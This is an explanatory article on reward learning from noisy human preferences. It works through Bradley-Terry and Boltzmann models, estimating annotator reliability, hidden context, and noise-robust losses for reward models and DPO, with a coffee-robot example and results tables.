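Bradley-Terry is therefore vulnerable to slips on easy questions. Suppose the true laptop weight is −11, so B is better by 10, and the owner accidentally clicks A. With a β of 1, that click favours H2 over the truth by about 16,000 to 1, and it takes eight correct votes to outweigh it.

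Christiano and colleagues noticed this problem and assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, because people's error rate does not fall to zero even when one option is far better. Half of random answers are right, so this amounts to Bradley-Terry with 5 per cent of answers flipped. The accidental click then counts against the truth by only 14 to 1, and three correct votes outweigh it.

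In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested two learning algorithms on walking and manipulation tasks, using simulated teachers they built with both kinds of error, each of which could be turned on separately. Both algorithms usually did fairly well when all the labels were correct, but often did poorly when the teacher's β was 1 or the teacher flipped 10 per cent of labels. The algorithms assumed Bradley-Terry choices and had no information about which teacher they faced.

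Data from people judging a task with a known reward could distinguish the two models. Under Bradley-Terry, the share of wrong answers falls from a half at a tie towards zero as the reward gap widens. Under constant flips it stays at ε, and under a mixture it falls and then levels off.

When the reward is unknown, one can still test whether Bradley-Terry or a constant flip rate fits a person's choices better by comparing three options. Suppose the person picks B over A 80 per cent of the time, and C over B 80 per cent of the time. Under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply, so the person should pick C over A with odds of 16 to 1, or 94 per cent of the time. If the person instead picks the worse option at a constant rate, they should pick C over A only 80 per cent of the time. The test needs many answers from one person, or from people who share a reward function.

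A simpler check is to ask the same questions again. The constant-flip model predicts equal consistency on every pair, whereas Bradley-Terry predicts less consistency when the two options are close in reward. In the three-day repeat test of chatbot answers, "much better" verdicts were more stable than milder ones, which weakly favours Bradley-Terry. Neither model can represent a bias that everyone shares, whatever the value of β or ε.

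### Strong preferences or careful answers?

The Boltzmann model multiplies the reward by β, so weights of −1 and −2 with a β of 3 predict the same choices as weights of −3 and −6 with a β of 1. The learner therefore can't distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences, however many answers it collects.

The usual response is to fix the scale by convention. The Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides on choice models, sets the equivalent of β to 1, with a warning that "not identifiable" does not mean "not existing". Christiano and colleagues leave β out and rescale the learned rewards to a fixed spread. A β of 1 therefore has meaning only once the units of reward are chosen. For example, if Lee and colleagues had doubled every reward in their simulated tasks, the same teacher, with the same β, would have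 made fewer mistakes.

Confusing β with the size of the rewards is often harmless when a robot has one owner, since doubling all the weights leaves the best path unchanged. It matters when two people share the robot. Suppose the first has a β of 3 and gains 1 unit from path B, while the second has a β of 1 and gains 3 units from path A. Each gives their preferred answer 95 per cent of the time. Path A gives the higher total reward, but the answers would look the same if the first person had the larger stake and the lower β. To tell β and reward size apart, researchers need outside information, such as answers to practice questions with a known reward, which they use to estimate β.

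Once β is known, mistakes help reveal the reward's weights. An owner with a β of 1 who picks B 73 per cent of the time must have a laptop weight of −2, given a time weight of −1. An owner who never errs picks B every time, whether the laptop weight is −1.1 or −50. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). With unlimited comparisons between pieces of trajectories, Boltzmann errors determine the reward of every possible step, while perfect answers leave at least the scale undetermined.

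The size of the weight matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a shortcut saves one unit of time but has a one-in-ten chance of carrying the cup over the laptop. The shortcut is worth taking if the laptop weight is −5 but not if it is −20, and knowing only that B beats A doesn't tell us which weight is right. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. If the owner chose A 27 per cent of the time only because they pressed the wrong button at a constant rate, the inferred weight of −2 would be meaningless.

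### Choices from a set that nobody lists

Jeon and colleagues argue that a person who guides the robot's arm or hits its stop button is making a choice, like someone comparing two videos, but from an implicit set of things the person could have done. They call this a *reward-rational choice*. To learn from such a choice, the learner needs the set of options and a *grounding*, a rule that links each option to robot behaviour. It can then put the rewards of those behaviours into the Boltzmann formula.

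| Input | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories | The trajectory itself |
| Praise or blame | Praise, blame | What the robot did; what the person had expected it to do |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the arm | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new position |
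| Stop command | Press the button, do nothing | Staying still from then on; carrying on as planned |

Ratings with more than two levels need an extra component. For graded comparisons, Afsharrad and colleagues use cut-off points to divide the difference in reward into ranges, with "slightly better" covering one range and "much better" the next. The model learns the cut-offs from the data.

**A stop command.** The robot sets off along path A, and the owner presses stop before it reaches the laptop. Suppose that failing to deliver the coffee costs 1 unit and that the robot stands still until the trip's three time units are over. Stopping then scores −3 − 1 = −4 under both hypotheses, while carrying on scores −5 under H1 and −3 under H2. With a β of 1:

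P(stop | H1) = exp(−4) / (exp(−4) + exp(−5)) = 0.73

P(stop | H2) = exp(−4) / (exp(−4) + exp(−3)) = 0.27

Pressing stop is therefore exactly as informative as one vote for path B. By the same calculation, doing nothing counts as a vote for path A, which is reasonable if the owner was watching but wrong if they were in another room. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) instead models the button as a choice among all the moments when the person could have stopped the robot. The modeller has to decide which description is more accurate.

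**A demonstration.** The owner guides the arm along path B. If A and B were the only possible paths, this would again raise the belief in H1 to 0.73. But suppose there are three nearly identical ways around the laptop and one way over it. With a β of 1:

P(this path | H1) = exp(−4) / (3 × exp(−4) + exp(−5)) = 0.30

P(this path | H2) = exp(−4) / (3 × exp(−4) + exp(−3)) = 0.17

The belief in H1 now rises only to 0.63. With one way around and three ways over, it would rise to 0.81. The owner did the same thing in each case, so the difference comes entirely from the near-duplicates.

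A real arm has too many possible paths to list, so the robot has to sample some alternatives. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm that carried a coffee mug, and one task was to keep it away from a laptop. When the robot sampled 100 alternatives or fewer, its conclusions from a single demonstration varied more from one sample to the next under the Boltzmann model than under their own model, but the difference disappeared with 300 or more. When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was the more consistent one with few alternatives.

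Leaving the alternatives out of the denominator is worse. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) gives the example of a robot that must learn whether to hold a cup horizontally or vertically. A learner with a high β that ignores the denominator always settles on vertical, even if the person demonstrates horizontal, because the vertical hypothesis gives every angle a higher reward than the horizontal one does.

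The implicit set can also include options the person never considered. Cundy and Filan describe someone who crosses a city by taxi because they only thought of taxis and walking, though borrowing a friend's bicycle might have been faster. A learner that includes the bicycle as an option may infer that this person enjoys sitting in taxis.

A common form lets the learner combine different kinds of feedback. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, the learner multiplies their probabilities, using a separate β for each type. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations narrowed down the reward fastest at first, and that comparisons were more useful later for fine-tuning.

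### Acting on a belief

The simplest way to use the belief is to maximise the mean reward, as Ghosal and colleagues do. After one vote for B with a β of 1, the mean laptop weight is 0.73 × −2 = −1.46. Path A then has a mean reward of −4.46 and path B −4, so the robot goes around. Methods that use large neural networks rarely compute a full belief over reward functions. Christiano and colleagues approximated one by training several reward models on random resamples of the comparisons and averaging their normalised outputs.

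Ghosal and colleagues describe a low β as risk-averse, because the belief stays spread over many reward functions. But a robot that acts on the mean of that belief ignores the spread. It behaves the same whether it is certain that the laptop weight is −1.5 or evenly split between 0 and −3. This is fine if a wrong path only wastes time, but less so if it could destroy the laptop.

A cautious robot can instead pick the path with the best worst case. Suppose the owner votes once for A, which lowers the probability of H1 to 0.27. A now has the higher mean reward, at −3.54 compared with −4 for B. But A could score −5 if H1 is true, while B scores −4 either way, so the cautious robot still picks B. It would pick B even after a thousand votes for A, because the probability of H1 never reaches exactly zero.

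A compromise is to judge each path by its average reward over the worst tenth of the belief. With a β of 1, the robot still goes around the laptop after two votes for A and crosses it after the third, when the belief in H1 has fallen to 0.05. If the robot assumes a β of 3, it crosses after a single vote for A.

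## How reliable should the learner assume the person to be?

A robot needs a value for the rationality coefficient β before it can turn an owner's answers into a belief about the reward. Many methods set β to 1 or another fixed number for every person and every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether measuring β instead is worthwhile.

### Practice questions with a known reward

Their method is to tell a person what the reward function is, ask for feedback that follows it, and choose the β that makes the responses most probable. For example, the coffee robot's owner could pretend that H1 is true, with weights of −1 for time and −2 for the laptop. If the owner then picks path B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best estimate of β is 1, rising to about 3 if they pick it in 95.

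The experiments used a grid of coloured tiles, where the reward depends on which colours an agent crosses. Each simulated person answered five queries about each of four practice rewards, from which the learner estimated β, and then five queries about a reward hidden from the learner. When the simulated people made Boltzmann errors, a learner that used the estimated β had almost as little regret as one given the true value. A learner that assumed a β of 1 did much worse if the person's true β was far below 1, but the wrong assumption did little harm if the true β was higher than 1.

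### Why it is safer to guess low

Suppose H1 is true, the coffee robot initially gives it a probability of 0.5, and the owner votes for path A by mistake. That probability falls to 0.27 if the robot assumes a β of 1, and to 0.05 if it assumes a β of 3. Ghosal and colleagues explain this asymmetry with three propositions.

When the person correctly chooses the better of two options, that choice is more probable under the true reward function than under one that ranks the two the wrong way round, whatever β above zero the learner assumes. For example, a vote for B is more probable under H1 than under H2. But the true reward function is not always a maximum-likelihood estimate, even if the person always chooses the best option. A laptop weight of −20 makes a vote for B even more probable than the true weight of −2 does.

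**A higher β makes the learner more confident.** When β is 0, an answer does not change the learner's belief. As β grows, the learner assigns a probability closer to zero to every reward function under which another choice would have been better.

**When the person makes a mistake, the penalty to the true reward function grows exponentially with β.** If the person chooses an option whose true reward is L lower than that of a better option, the choice has a probability of at most exp(−β × L) under the true reward function, because the better option is also in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. For the mistaken vote, L is 1, so this limit is 0.37 at a β of 1 and 0.05 at a β of 3.

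The difference can change what the robot does when it also has other evidence. Suppose earlier remarks had raised the robot's belief in H1 to 0.8. After a correct vote for B, it goes around the laptop whether β is 1 or 3. After a mistaken vote for A, the belief falls to 0.60 if β is 1, and the robot still goes around. If β is 3, the belief falls to 0.17, and the robot carries the coffee over the laptop.

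Underestimating the person's reliability can also slow learning. If the robot starts with a belief of 0.2 in H1, one correct vote raises it to 0.83 with a β of 3 but only to 0.40 with a β of 1, so a robot that assumes the lower β needs a second vote before it favors H1. This problem does not arise for Ghosal and colleagues, who start from a uniform belief.

### People who are biased, not just noisy

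Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards, "extremal" people judged a trip by its most intense moment, and optimistic people overestimated the chance of good outcomes. In demonstrations, estimating β reduced regret for myopic and extremal people, but not for optimistic ones. When a simulated person was both myopic and extremal, regret (0 is perfect and 1 is no better than random behaviour) was 0.37 with β set to 1, 0.11 with β estimated, and 0.05 when the learner knew the exact biases.

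The results for optimism were worse partly because the best-fitting β varied across reward functions, so an estimate from practice rewards did not carry over to others. Another reason was that, at some levels of bias, every candidate reward explained the behaviour about equally well, so the learner could not identify the true one. A low β makes the learner cautious about biased answers but does not specify the direction of the bias.

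### The best question depends on β

In their simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when β was high and less informative when it was low, even though the person was equally reliable at both. A demonstrator chooses from a huge set of possible trajectories, most of which reveal little about the reward, and a person with a low β often chooses one of those. A comparison restricts the choice to two options, and the learner can pick a revealing pair, but it may ask about a feature the person doesn't care about. The dependence on β qualifies the advice to start with demonstrations and fine-tune with comparisons, which Jeon and colleagues' results support.

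A wrong β can therefore lead the learner to choose the wrong questions. In one simulation, people had a β of 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations, but the learner assumed 1 for both. Correcting β when choosing questions was particularly important, because the learner had treated both sources as equally reliable when comparisons were better. Underestimating β for comparisons did real harm in this simulation.

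In a user study, seven people then steered a marker through the grid at six steps per second, and it kept sliding if they did not press a key in time. They also compared pairs of finished routes with no time limit. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, which were shown on the screen. The learner estimated β from four of a person's rewards and tried to infer the fifth, holding out each reward in turn, for 35 trials in all. It inferred the reward better with an estimated β than with a β of 1 when it used demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when it chose which kind of feedback to use (p = 0.0001). Estimating β made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were close to perfect. Each person contributed five trials, so the results are not fully independent and the p-values probably overstate the certainty.

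The main practical obstacle is that the person has to adopt a reward that is not their own. They may follow a colour chart more or less carefully than their own feelings about a laptop, and then the estimate of β will be wrong for questions about their own preferences.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Annotators who judge chatbot answers rarely get practice rewards. But several of them often judge the same pair, and the pattern of agreement is evidence about who is reliable. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published what became the standard way to estimate the right answers and the annotators' accuracy together. In its simplest form, it works like this:

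1. Take the majority answer to each question as provisionally right, and score each annotator against it.
2. Use those scores to calculate how likely each answer is to be right.
3. Score the annotators again, but give only partial credit for agreeing with an uncertain answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose X, Y and Z judge 20 pairs. All three agree on 11, Z is outvoted on 7, and X and Y are outvoted on one each. Measured against the majority, X and Y are each right 95 per cent of the time and Z 65 per cent. If votes are then weighted by these estimates, the votes of X and Y cancel on the pair where X and Z outvoted Y, because X and Y are equally reliable. That leaves only Z's vote, so the majority answer is just 65 per cent likely to be right. Z gets 0.65 of a point for that pair instead of a full point, and the same for the pair where Y and Z outvoted X. Z's estimated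 accuracy drops to 62 per cent, then settles at 61 as the calculation is repeated.

Step 2 is Bayes' rule. Each vote multiplies the odds on an answer by the annotator's accuracy divided by their error rate, so in logarithms the votes add up with these weights:

weight = log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

An annotator who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of log 9 = 2.20, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time gets log 1.5 = 0.41. One good annotator therefore slightly outweighs five poor ones. If the good annotator votes for B and the other five vote for A, B is 54 per cent likely to be right. This assumes their errors are independent. If the five all favoured the longer answer, their votes together would count for little more than one vote.

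The full method replaces the single accuracy with a table of how often the annotator gives each response for each true answer. This table can describe someone who calls a tie whenever they are unsure. The method also needs most annotators to be better than chance, because the pattern of agreement would be the same if everyone were wrong.

This basic version treats all questions as equally hard. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, in which the chance of a correct answer is a logistic function of the product of the annotator's ability and the item's easiness. If we take ability as β and easiness as the gap in reward, this is the Bradley-Terry model with a separate β for each person. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares methods of this kind, which give almost no weight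 to comparisons from someone with a very low β. An older method, CrowdBT, instead assumes that each person gives the Bradley-Terry model's answer with probability η and the opposite answer otherwise, so 1 − η is that person's flip rate. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) notes that plain Bradley-Terry, which treats all workers alike, does badly when their reliability varies.

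Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid and Skene's method to 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers by 227 annotators. The average estimated reliability was 0.65, while choosing at random among "first", "second" and "tie" would score 0.33. Some annotators scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. The method classified 29 per cent of the pairs as ties, compared with 12 per cent when every annotator counted equally. The researchers left these ties out of training and gave more weight to the remaining pairs on which reliable annotators agreed more strongly.

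With one common training method, the chatbot's win rate on a benchmark that corrects for answer length rose from 35.6 to 38.3 per cent. Without the reliability estimates, the win rate was 35.8 per cent, so the estimates accounted for most of the gain. Huang and colleagues also report gains on a second dataset, but it doesn't identify annotators, so they treated each position in the list of ratings as one person. If many people's ratings share a position, it isn't clear whose reliability the estimate describes.

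Agreement is no help when each person judges answers to their own private question, as chatbot users do. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose to generate the two answers with a strong and a weak model. If attentive users prefer the strong model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η should choose it with probability

½ + η × (μ − ½)

A user who picks the strong model 60 per cent of the time could be fully attentive (η = 1, μ = 0.6) or clicking at random most of the time (η = 0.2, μ = 1). To tell which, the company must estimate μ, for instance by having experts label a few dozen pairs.

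Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. Training only on the most attentive 80 per cent raised the chatbot's win rate over its untrained version by 1 to 6 percentage points. The filter had no effect when the two models were equally good. It would also give a lower score to a real user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's answers, perhaps because they are shorter.

### Choosing whom to ask

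Once a learner has estimates of people's reliability, it can use them to decide whom to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) sets out this problem for teachers who follow the Boltzmann model. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) add that questions take money or time, so at each step the learner must either act on what it knows or choose a teacher to ask. Their algorithm simulates possible futures to find the better option.

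A learner can also compare teachers' βs without knowing the reward. If the teachers want the same thing and judge the same pair of options, the logarithm of each teacher's odds of picking the better option is their β times the same unknown difference in reward. A teacher who picks the better option 95 per cent of the time therefore has about three times the β of one who picks it 73 per cent of the time.

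The most reliable teacher is not always the best one to ask. Freedman and colleagues describe a system that recommends conferences to a student and can consult three professors. It needs to know how much more relevant applied papers are than benchmark papers and, as with the laptop weight, only a teacher who sometimes errs reveals the size of the gap. Moderate noise can reveal it, but the noisy professor in their example has a β of 0.01. With true relevance scores of 8 and 5, that professor picks the more relevant kind 50.7 per cent of the time. Telling this gap of 3 from a gap of 1 would take roughly 40,000 answers, and the simulations lasted 1,000 steps.

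In those simulations, the algorithm earned more than methods that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped, but those methods were weak baselines because they estimated the reward from the near-random professor's answers. The algorithm also did much better when it could choose which professor to ask than when it got a random one. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, and that a learner might then stop asking people from some groups.

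### A separate β for each comparison

A careful person can still fall for a particular trap. In a famous experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate. Most then judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, therefore vary β by comparison. A language model estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the learner sets

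β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, for example, a label with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. Since D depends on the answer the person chose, someone who avoids the trap keeps their full influence.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions with known right answers. They constructed training labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four, then trained a language model on the resulting rewards. When β varied by label, the model gave the right answer 67.6 per cent of the time, up from 42.4 per cent before training. With β fixed at 0.1 or 1, it was right only about 1.7 per cent of the time. Changing β for every label at once only rescales the learned reward, so the labels still favour the biased answer three to one. Under the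 formula above, three biased labels with a β of 0.02 have far less influence than one sound label with a β of 0.98.

The method's success depends on how well the language model that acts as judge detects bias. For the 21 types of bias it detected with more than 85 per cent accuracy, the share of right answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types where it was close to guessing, the gain was at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples per type to correct the judge when it pointed the wrong way. No people gave labels in these tests, and most chatbot comparisons have no right answer to check against. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule someone's stated preference risks paternalism.

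### Is the minority wrong?

Most of these methods assume that everyone shares one reward function. Suppose that 70 of 100 owners want to protect their laptops, while 30 use cups with lids and don't mind path A. If the answers to half of the questions depend on the risk to the laptop, each lid user agrees with the majority half the time and gets a weight of log 1 = 0. If more than half of the questions depend on it, the weight is negative, and the learner counts a lid user's vote for path A as evidence for path B. The lid users made no mistakes, but collecting more answers would only increase the learner's confidence that they did.

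Whether it is legitimate to discount annotators who disagree depends on why they were asked. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgement, those who supply evidence about some fact, and those who have the authority to decide. Discounting annotators who disagree makes sense if they keep getting a fact wrong, but if they have the authority to decide, it denies them that authority.

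Alternatively, the learner could weight people by how consistent they are with themselves, as Ghafouri and colleagues propose. The lid users would then keep their full weight. But consistency can correlate with people's opinions. In the data on harmful requests, the less consistent annotators were also more lenient, so this weighting would make the verdicts stricter.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) propose a model that does not require deciding who is right. They use *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the lid on the cup. They prove that, when there is hidden context, a standard Bradley-Terry reward model ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average chance of being preferred to another option. Their example is a chatbot that advises college applicants,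 most of them well off, on whether to apply for a Pell Grant, a form of US aid for low-income students. Suppose that including information about the grant lowers reward by 1 unit for 80 per cent of users, because it wastes their time, and raises it by 10 units for the other 20 per cent. Including it raises average reward by 1.2 units, but the reward model learns to favour leaving it out because four in five users prefer answers without it.

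Their solution is to predict a distribution of rewards for each option instead of a single number. In one version, each option has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An option that some people love and others hate should get a large σ.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The answers themselves accounted for 89 per cent of the predicted variation in reward on the helpfulness data and 77 per cent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when the two were mixed. The model had thus detected the conflict between the two criteria without being given any information about it. The researchers then scored each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its distribution, to penalise answers that did badly on either criterion.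 On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. The better of the two models that used the new scoring did so 13 per cent of the time, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Without that scoring, the same model did so 32 per cent of the time.

The method therefore detects disagreement well but, like the Bradley-Terry model, cannot be used to distinguish differences in taste from mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat random mistakes as one more kind of hidden context.

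It also doesn't recover how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people always choose what is best for them, no method can reliably rank options by average reward from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. If the grant information were worth 2 units to low-income students instead of 10, its average value would fall from 1.2 to −0.4, but everyone would still vote the same way.

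Cautious scoring doesn't reliably protect minorities either. These two sets of rewards produce identical votes, because every student has the same preference in both:

| | Include the information | Leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1: better-off students | −1 | 0 |
| Version 1: low-income students | +10 | 0 |
| Version 2: better-off students | 0 | +1 |
| Version 2: low-income students | 0 | −10 |

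A learner that considers the worst case leaves the information out in version 1 and includes it in version 2. Comparisons with other options can lead the model to either version, but the model then relies on the assumption that the rewards of different options vary independently, even though the same student judges them all.

Even with a perfect estimate of the distribution, the coffee robot would still use one path for everyone. If it is cautious, it will choose path B, which leaves the lid users 1 unit worse off on every trip. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) describes a similar failure in a language model that was trained as if it had a single annotator and could not capture the conflicting preferences of two. To do better, the robot has to remember which owner gave which answers, so it can take path A for the lid users and path B for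 the rest.

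## How are reward models trained on labels that are partly wrong?

The reliability estimates described so far need either practice questions with a known reward or several people judging the same pair. Many datasets have neither. They contain one label per pair and no record of who gave it. The training method then has to limit the effect of wrong labels without information about which ones are wrong.

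### How one wrong label pulls the model

Reward models usually learn by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*. For each pair, the *margin* m is the model's reward for the option labelled as better minus its reward for the other option. The loss is

L(m) = −log σ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m))

where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)) is the Bradley-Terry probability of the label when β is 1. At each training step, the loss pushes m upwards with a strength of 1 − σ(m). A label that the model already predicts therefore has little effect, and a label that contradicts a confident prediction has a large one.

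Suppose the coffee robot has correctly learned a laptop weight of −5, which puts path B ahead of path A by 4. Another vote for B widens the lead with a strength of 0.018. An accidental vote for A narrows it with a strength of 0.982, so one wrong label cancels 55 correct ones.

When many people vote on the same pair, these forces balance at a margin that matches the share of votes. If each pair has only one label, no other label on that pair counteracts a wrong one, and a large neural network can eventually memorise it.

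Researchers published several of the corrections below for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on a mathematical fact about the language model that earns the most reward while staying close to the original model. The reward of an answer can be recovered from that model's probabilities:

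reward = τ × log(new probability / original probability) + a constant for the prompt

Here τ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. The constant cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. DPO puts this expression into the cross-entropy loss and trains the language model directly. Wrong labels affect the margin in the same way as before, so a correction to L works for both reward models and DPO.

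### Correcting the loss

*Label smoothing* treats every label as only probably right. With an assumed flip rate ε, the loss becomes

(1 − ε) × L(m) + ε × L(−m)

The slope of this loss is σ(m) − (1 − ε), which is zero when the margin m equals log((1 − ε) / ε). If ε is 0.2, that margin is log 4, or about 1.39. Above it, even a correct label pushes the margin back down, so a network can't lower the loss by memorising labels with total confidence.

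Smoothing does not correct for the noise, however. If 20 per cent of labels are flipped, ordinary training on repeated votes settles at a margin of 1.39, and smoothing lowers it to 0.75. The better option still scores higher, but the learned margin is even further from the true one.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a loss that does undo the noise on average. Natarajan had helped to develop the same correction for ordinary classification a decade earlier. It subtracts the loss on the flipped label instead of adding it:

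D(m) = [(1 − ε) × L(m) − ε × L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why this works, let m be the margin for the correct label. The recorded label has margin m with probability 1 − ε and −m with probability ε, so the average of D is

[(1 − ε) × ((1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)) + ε × ((1 − ε)L(−m) − εL(m))] / (1 − 2ε)

= [(1 − ε)² − ε²] × L(m) / (1 − 2ε) = L(m)

The L(−m) terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. What remains is the loss on clean labels.

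Another approach is to include flipped labels in the model of the human, as Christiano and colleagues did. The loss is then −log((1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)), where ε is the probability that a label is flipped and m is the margin by which the reward model favors the labeled choice. A label that contradicts a very large margin has almost no effect on the gradient, because the human model can account for it as a labeling mistake.

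The table compares the four losses in the coffee example, where B leads by 4 and ε is 0.2. A positive number means the loss widens B's lead, and a negative number means it narrows the lead.

| Loss | Correct label | Wrong label | Average with 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.018 | −0.982 | −0.182 |
| Label smoothing | −0.182 | −0.782 | −0.302 |
| Debiased | +0.351 | −1.315 | +0.018 |
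| Flips in the human model | +0.013 | −0.050 | +0.001 |

Only the debiased loss gives the same gradient, on average, as a clean label would, but it amplifies the gradients from correct and wrong labels alike and relies on the wrong ones to cancel the excess from the correct ones.

Debiasing increases the variance of the loss, and the increase grows with ε. The debiased loss is 1.33 × L(m) − 0.33 × L(−m) at an ε of 0.2, and 3 × L(m) − 2 × L(−m) at 0.4. For a pair with a margin of 1, the clean loss is 0.31. At an ε of 0.2, the debiased loss for that pair is −0.02 if the label is right and 1.65 if it is wrong. At 0.4, it is −1.69 or 3.31. Weighted by their probabilities, both pairs of values average 0.31, but the standard deviation rises from 0.67 to 2.45, so the learner needs more than 13 times as many labels for an equally precise estimate. At 0.5, the labels carry no information and the formula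 divides by zero.

The debiased loss also has no lower bound. A larger margin always reduces it, so a network that can fit each pair separately may keep increasing its margins indefinitely unless training stops early or penalises large rewards.

A wrong guess about ε makes this better or worse. If the learner assumes 0.2 but the true rate is 0.3, the average loss is 0.83 × L(m) + 0.17 × L(−m), which corrects only part of the noise. If the true rate is 0.1, the average loss is 1.17 × L(m) − 0.17 × L(−m), so even the average loss keeps falling without limit as the margins grow. Assuming too little noise is therefore safer here, whereas assuming too much is safer with the rationality coefficient. Published estimates of the noise in HH-RLHF differ too widely to determine which ε to use.

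These corrections are unnecessary when labeling mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model and so occur mostly between options of nearly equal value. The ordinary loss already accounts for such mistakes, and debiasing the loss would exaggerate the differences between options.

### Giving suspect pairs less weight

Other methods try to find the wrong labels, usually by looking for a high loss, because a model trained on mostly correct labels gives wrong ones a low probability. Filtering drops the high-loss pairs, while reweighting keeps them but reduces their influence.

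Dr.DPO (2024) gives each pair a weight that falls as its loss rises. In the simplest setting, the weight is proportional to σ(m). The accidental vote for path A then pulls with a strength of 0.982 × 0.018, the same as a correct vote for B (0.018 × 0.982), so the majority decides. But the weights depend on what the model has already learned, so if it starts out wrong, the labels that could correct it get less weight.

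In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) reweight individual tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A rejected answer can contain several correct sentences, so they argue that training should not penalize all of it equally. Their method ranks every token in a batch by the probability the model gives it. It then gives less weight to positions where the rejected answer's token ranks far above the chosen answer's token.

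They randomly flipped 30 per cent of the labels in the AlpacaFarm dataset, then compared this method with older ones. The table shows how often a GPT model preferred the trained model's answers.

| Method | How it handles noise | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Ignores it | 56.8% | 46.3% |
| cDPO | Label smoothing | 60.5% | 46.9% |
| rDPO | Debiased loss | 62.1% | 50.4% |
| fDPO | Filters pairs | 60.7% | 48.7% |
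| Dr.DPO | Weights pairs | 61.6% | 52.5% |
| SamS | Selects pairs for each batch | 64.8% | 53.8% |
| PORT | Weights tokens | 67.6% | 53.6% |

The debiased loss assumes that labels flip at a constant rate, as they did here, and it beat label smoothing on both models. SamS did better still, perhaps because selecting pairs avoids the extra variance. PORT's lead is harder to interpret. With the settings Zhu and colleagues used, its weights can only range from about 1.1 to 2.0, so no token's weight gets close to zero. PORT also enlarges every margin by roughly half, which might account for some of the gain.

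PORT's lead over DPO also depended on the type of noise. When 40 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF were flipped at random, PORT's win rate was 12.5 percentage points higher than DPO's. When the simulated errors were more common on near-ties, it was 9 points higher.

### When the flips follow a pattern

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested a more damaging kind of error. Besides flipping labels at random, they flipped labels in HH-RLHF by answer length, so that the labels favoured shorter answers. Their method, GAPO, finds the small change to the model's parameters that most reduces the average margin in a batch. It then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins shrink most under that change, on the theory that their labels are fragile.

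The table shows accuracy on test pairs for a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Dr.DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 20% at random | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| 40% at random | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% |
| 10% by length | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% by length | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 40% by length | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

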